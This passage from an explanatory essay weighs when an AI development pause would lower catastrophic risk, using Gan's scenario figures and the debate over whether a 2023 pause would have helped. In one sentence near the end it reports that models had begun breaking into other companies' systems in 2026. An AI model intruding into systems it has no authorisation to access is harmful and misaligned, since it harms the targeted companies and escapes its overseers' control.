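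The worry about a sudden leap after a pause is less clear-cut. In Gan's scenario, a year's halt at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because companies have more computing power when they resume and spend less time at the dangerous levels. This assumes that a gain in ability is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If quick gains are much more dangerous, the leap could make the pause harmful.

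### Would a pause in 2023 have been a mistake?

Gan's scenario begins in the future, when AI fully automates software engineering. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave median estimates for this between 2027 and 2030. A pause that is early in Gan's sense would have looked very late to the people who called for one in 2023.

Karnofsky's 2026 defence of Anthropic's revised policy set off a dispute about that earlier call. One side argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a later one triggered by the original gates. On this view, a 2023 pause would have prevented very little harm, because the models of the time posed almost no catastrophic risk, and it would have kept researchers from studying stronger models. The value-of-a-month formula supports this argument if safety research on the 2023 models would have produced little of lasting use.

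The other side mostly agreed that a short pause in 2023 would have achieved little by itself, but would have supported one because it might have made later pauses more likely. It thought the ideal time to stop would be when AI reached about the level of ability it expected in early 2027. But it also thought governments were so far from being able to coordinate a halt that they should start slowing development at once, through liability for harm, taxes on chips or limits on new data centres. The first side answered that almost no government had shown any interest in deliberately slowing AI, whereas tests and safeguards had changed what companies did and had shaped laws.

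The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether acting early strengthens or weakens the will to act later, and less about 2023. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow AI development sharply now, but they agree on trying moderate measures immediately. These measures would give officials practice and set a precedent, while a government that waits for the right moment may change its mind or recognise the moment too late.

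By Gan's figures, a well-timed 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. If a pause in 2023 had made that later pause 5 percentage points more likely, it would have lowered the risk by 3 points, even if it had prevented no harm at the time. If it had instead discredited the idea and made the later pause 5 points less likely, it would have raised the risk by 3 points. There is little evidence for either effect. Support for pacing grew in 2026 without an earlier pause, after models had begun breaking into other companies' systems, which suggests that visible danger persuades more people than an early halt would have. But the signatories of the July letter asked only for the means to slow down, and nobody yet knows how much of that support would survive an actual halt.
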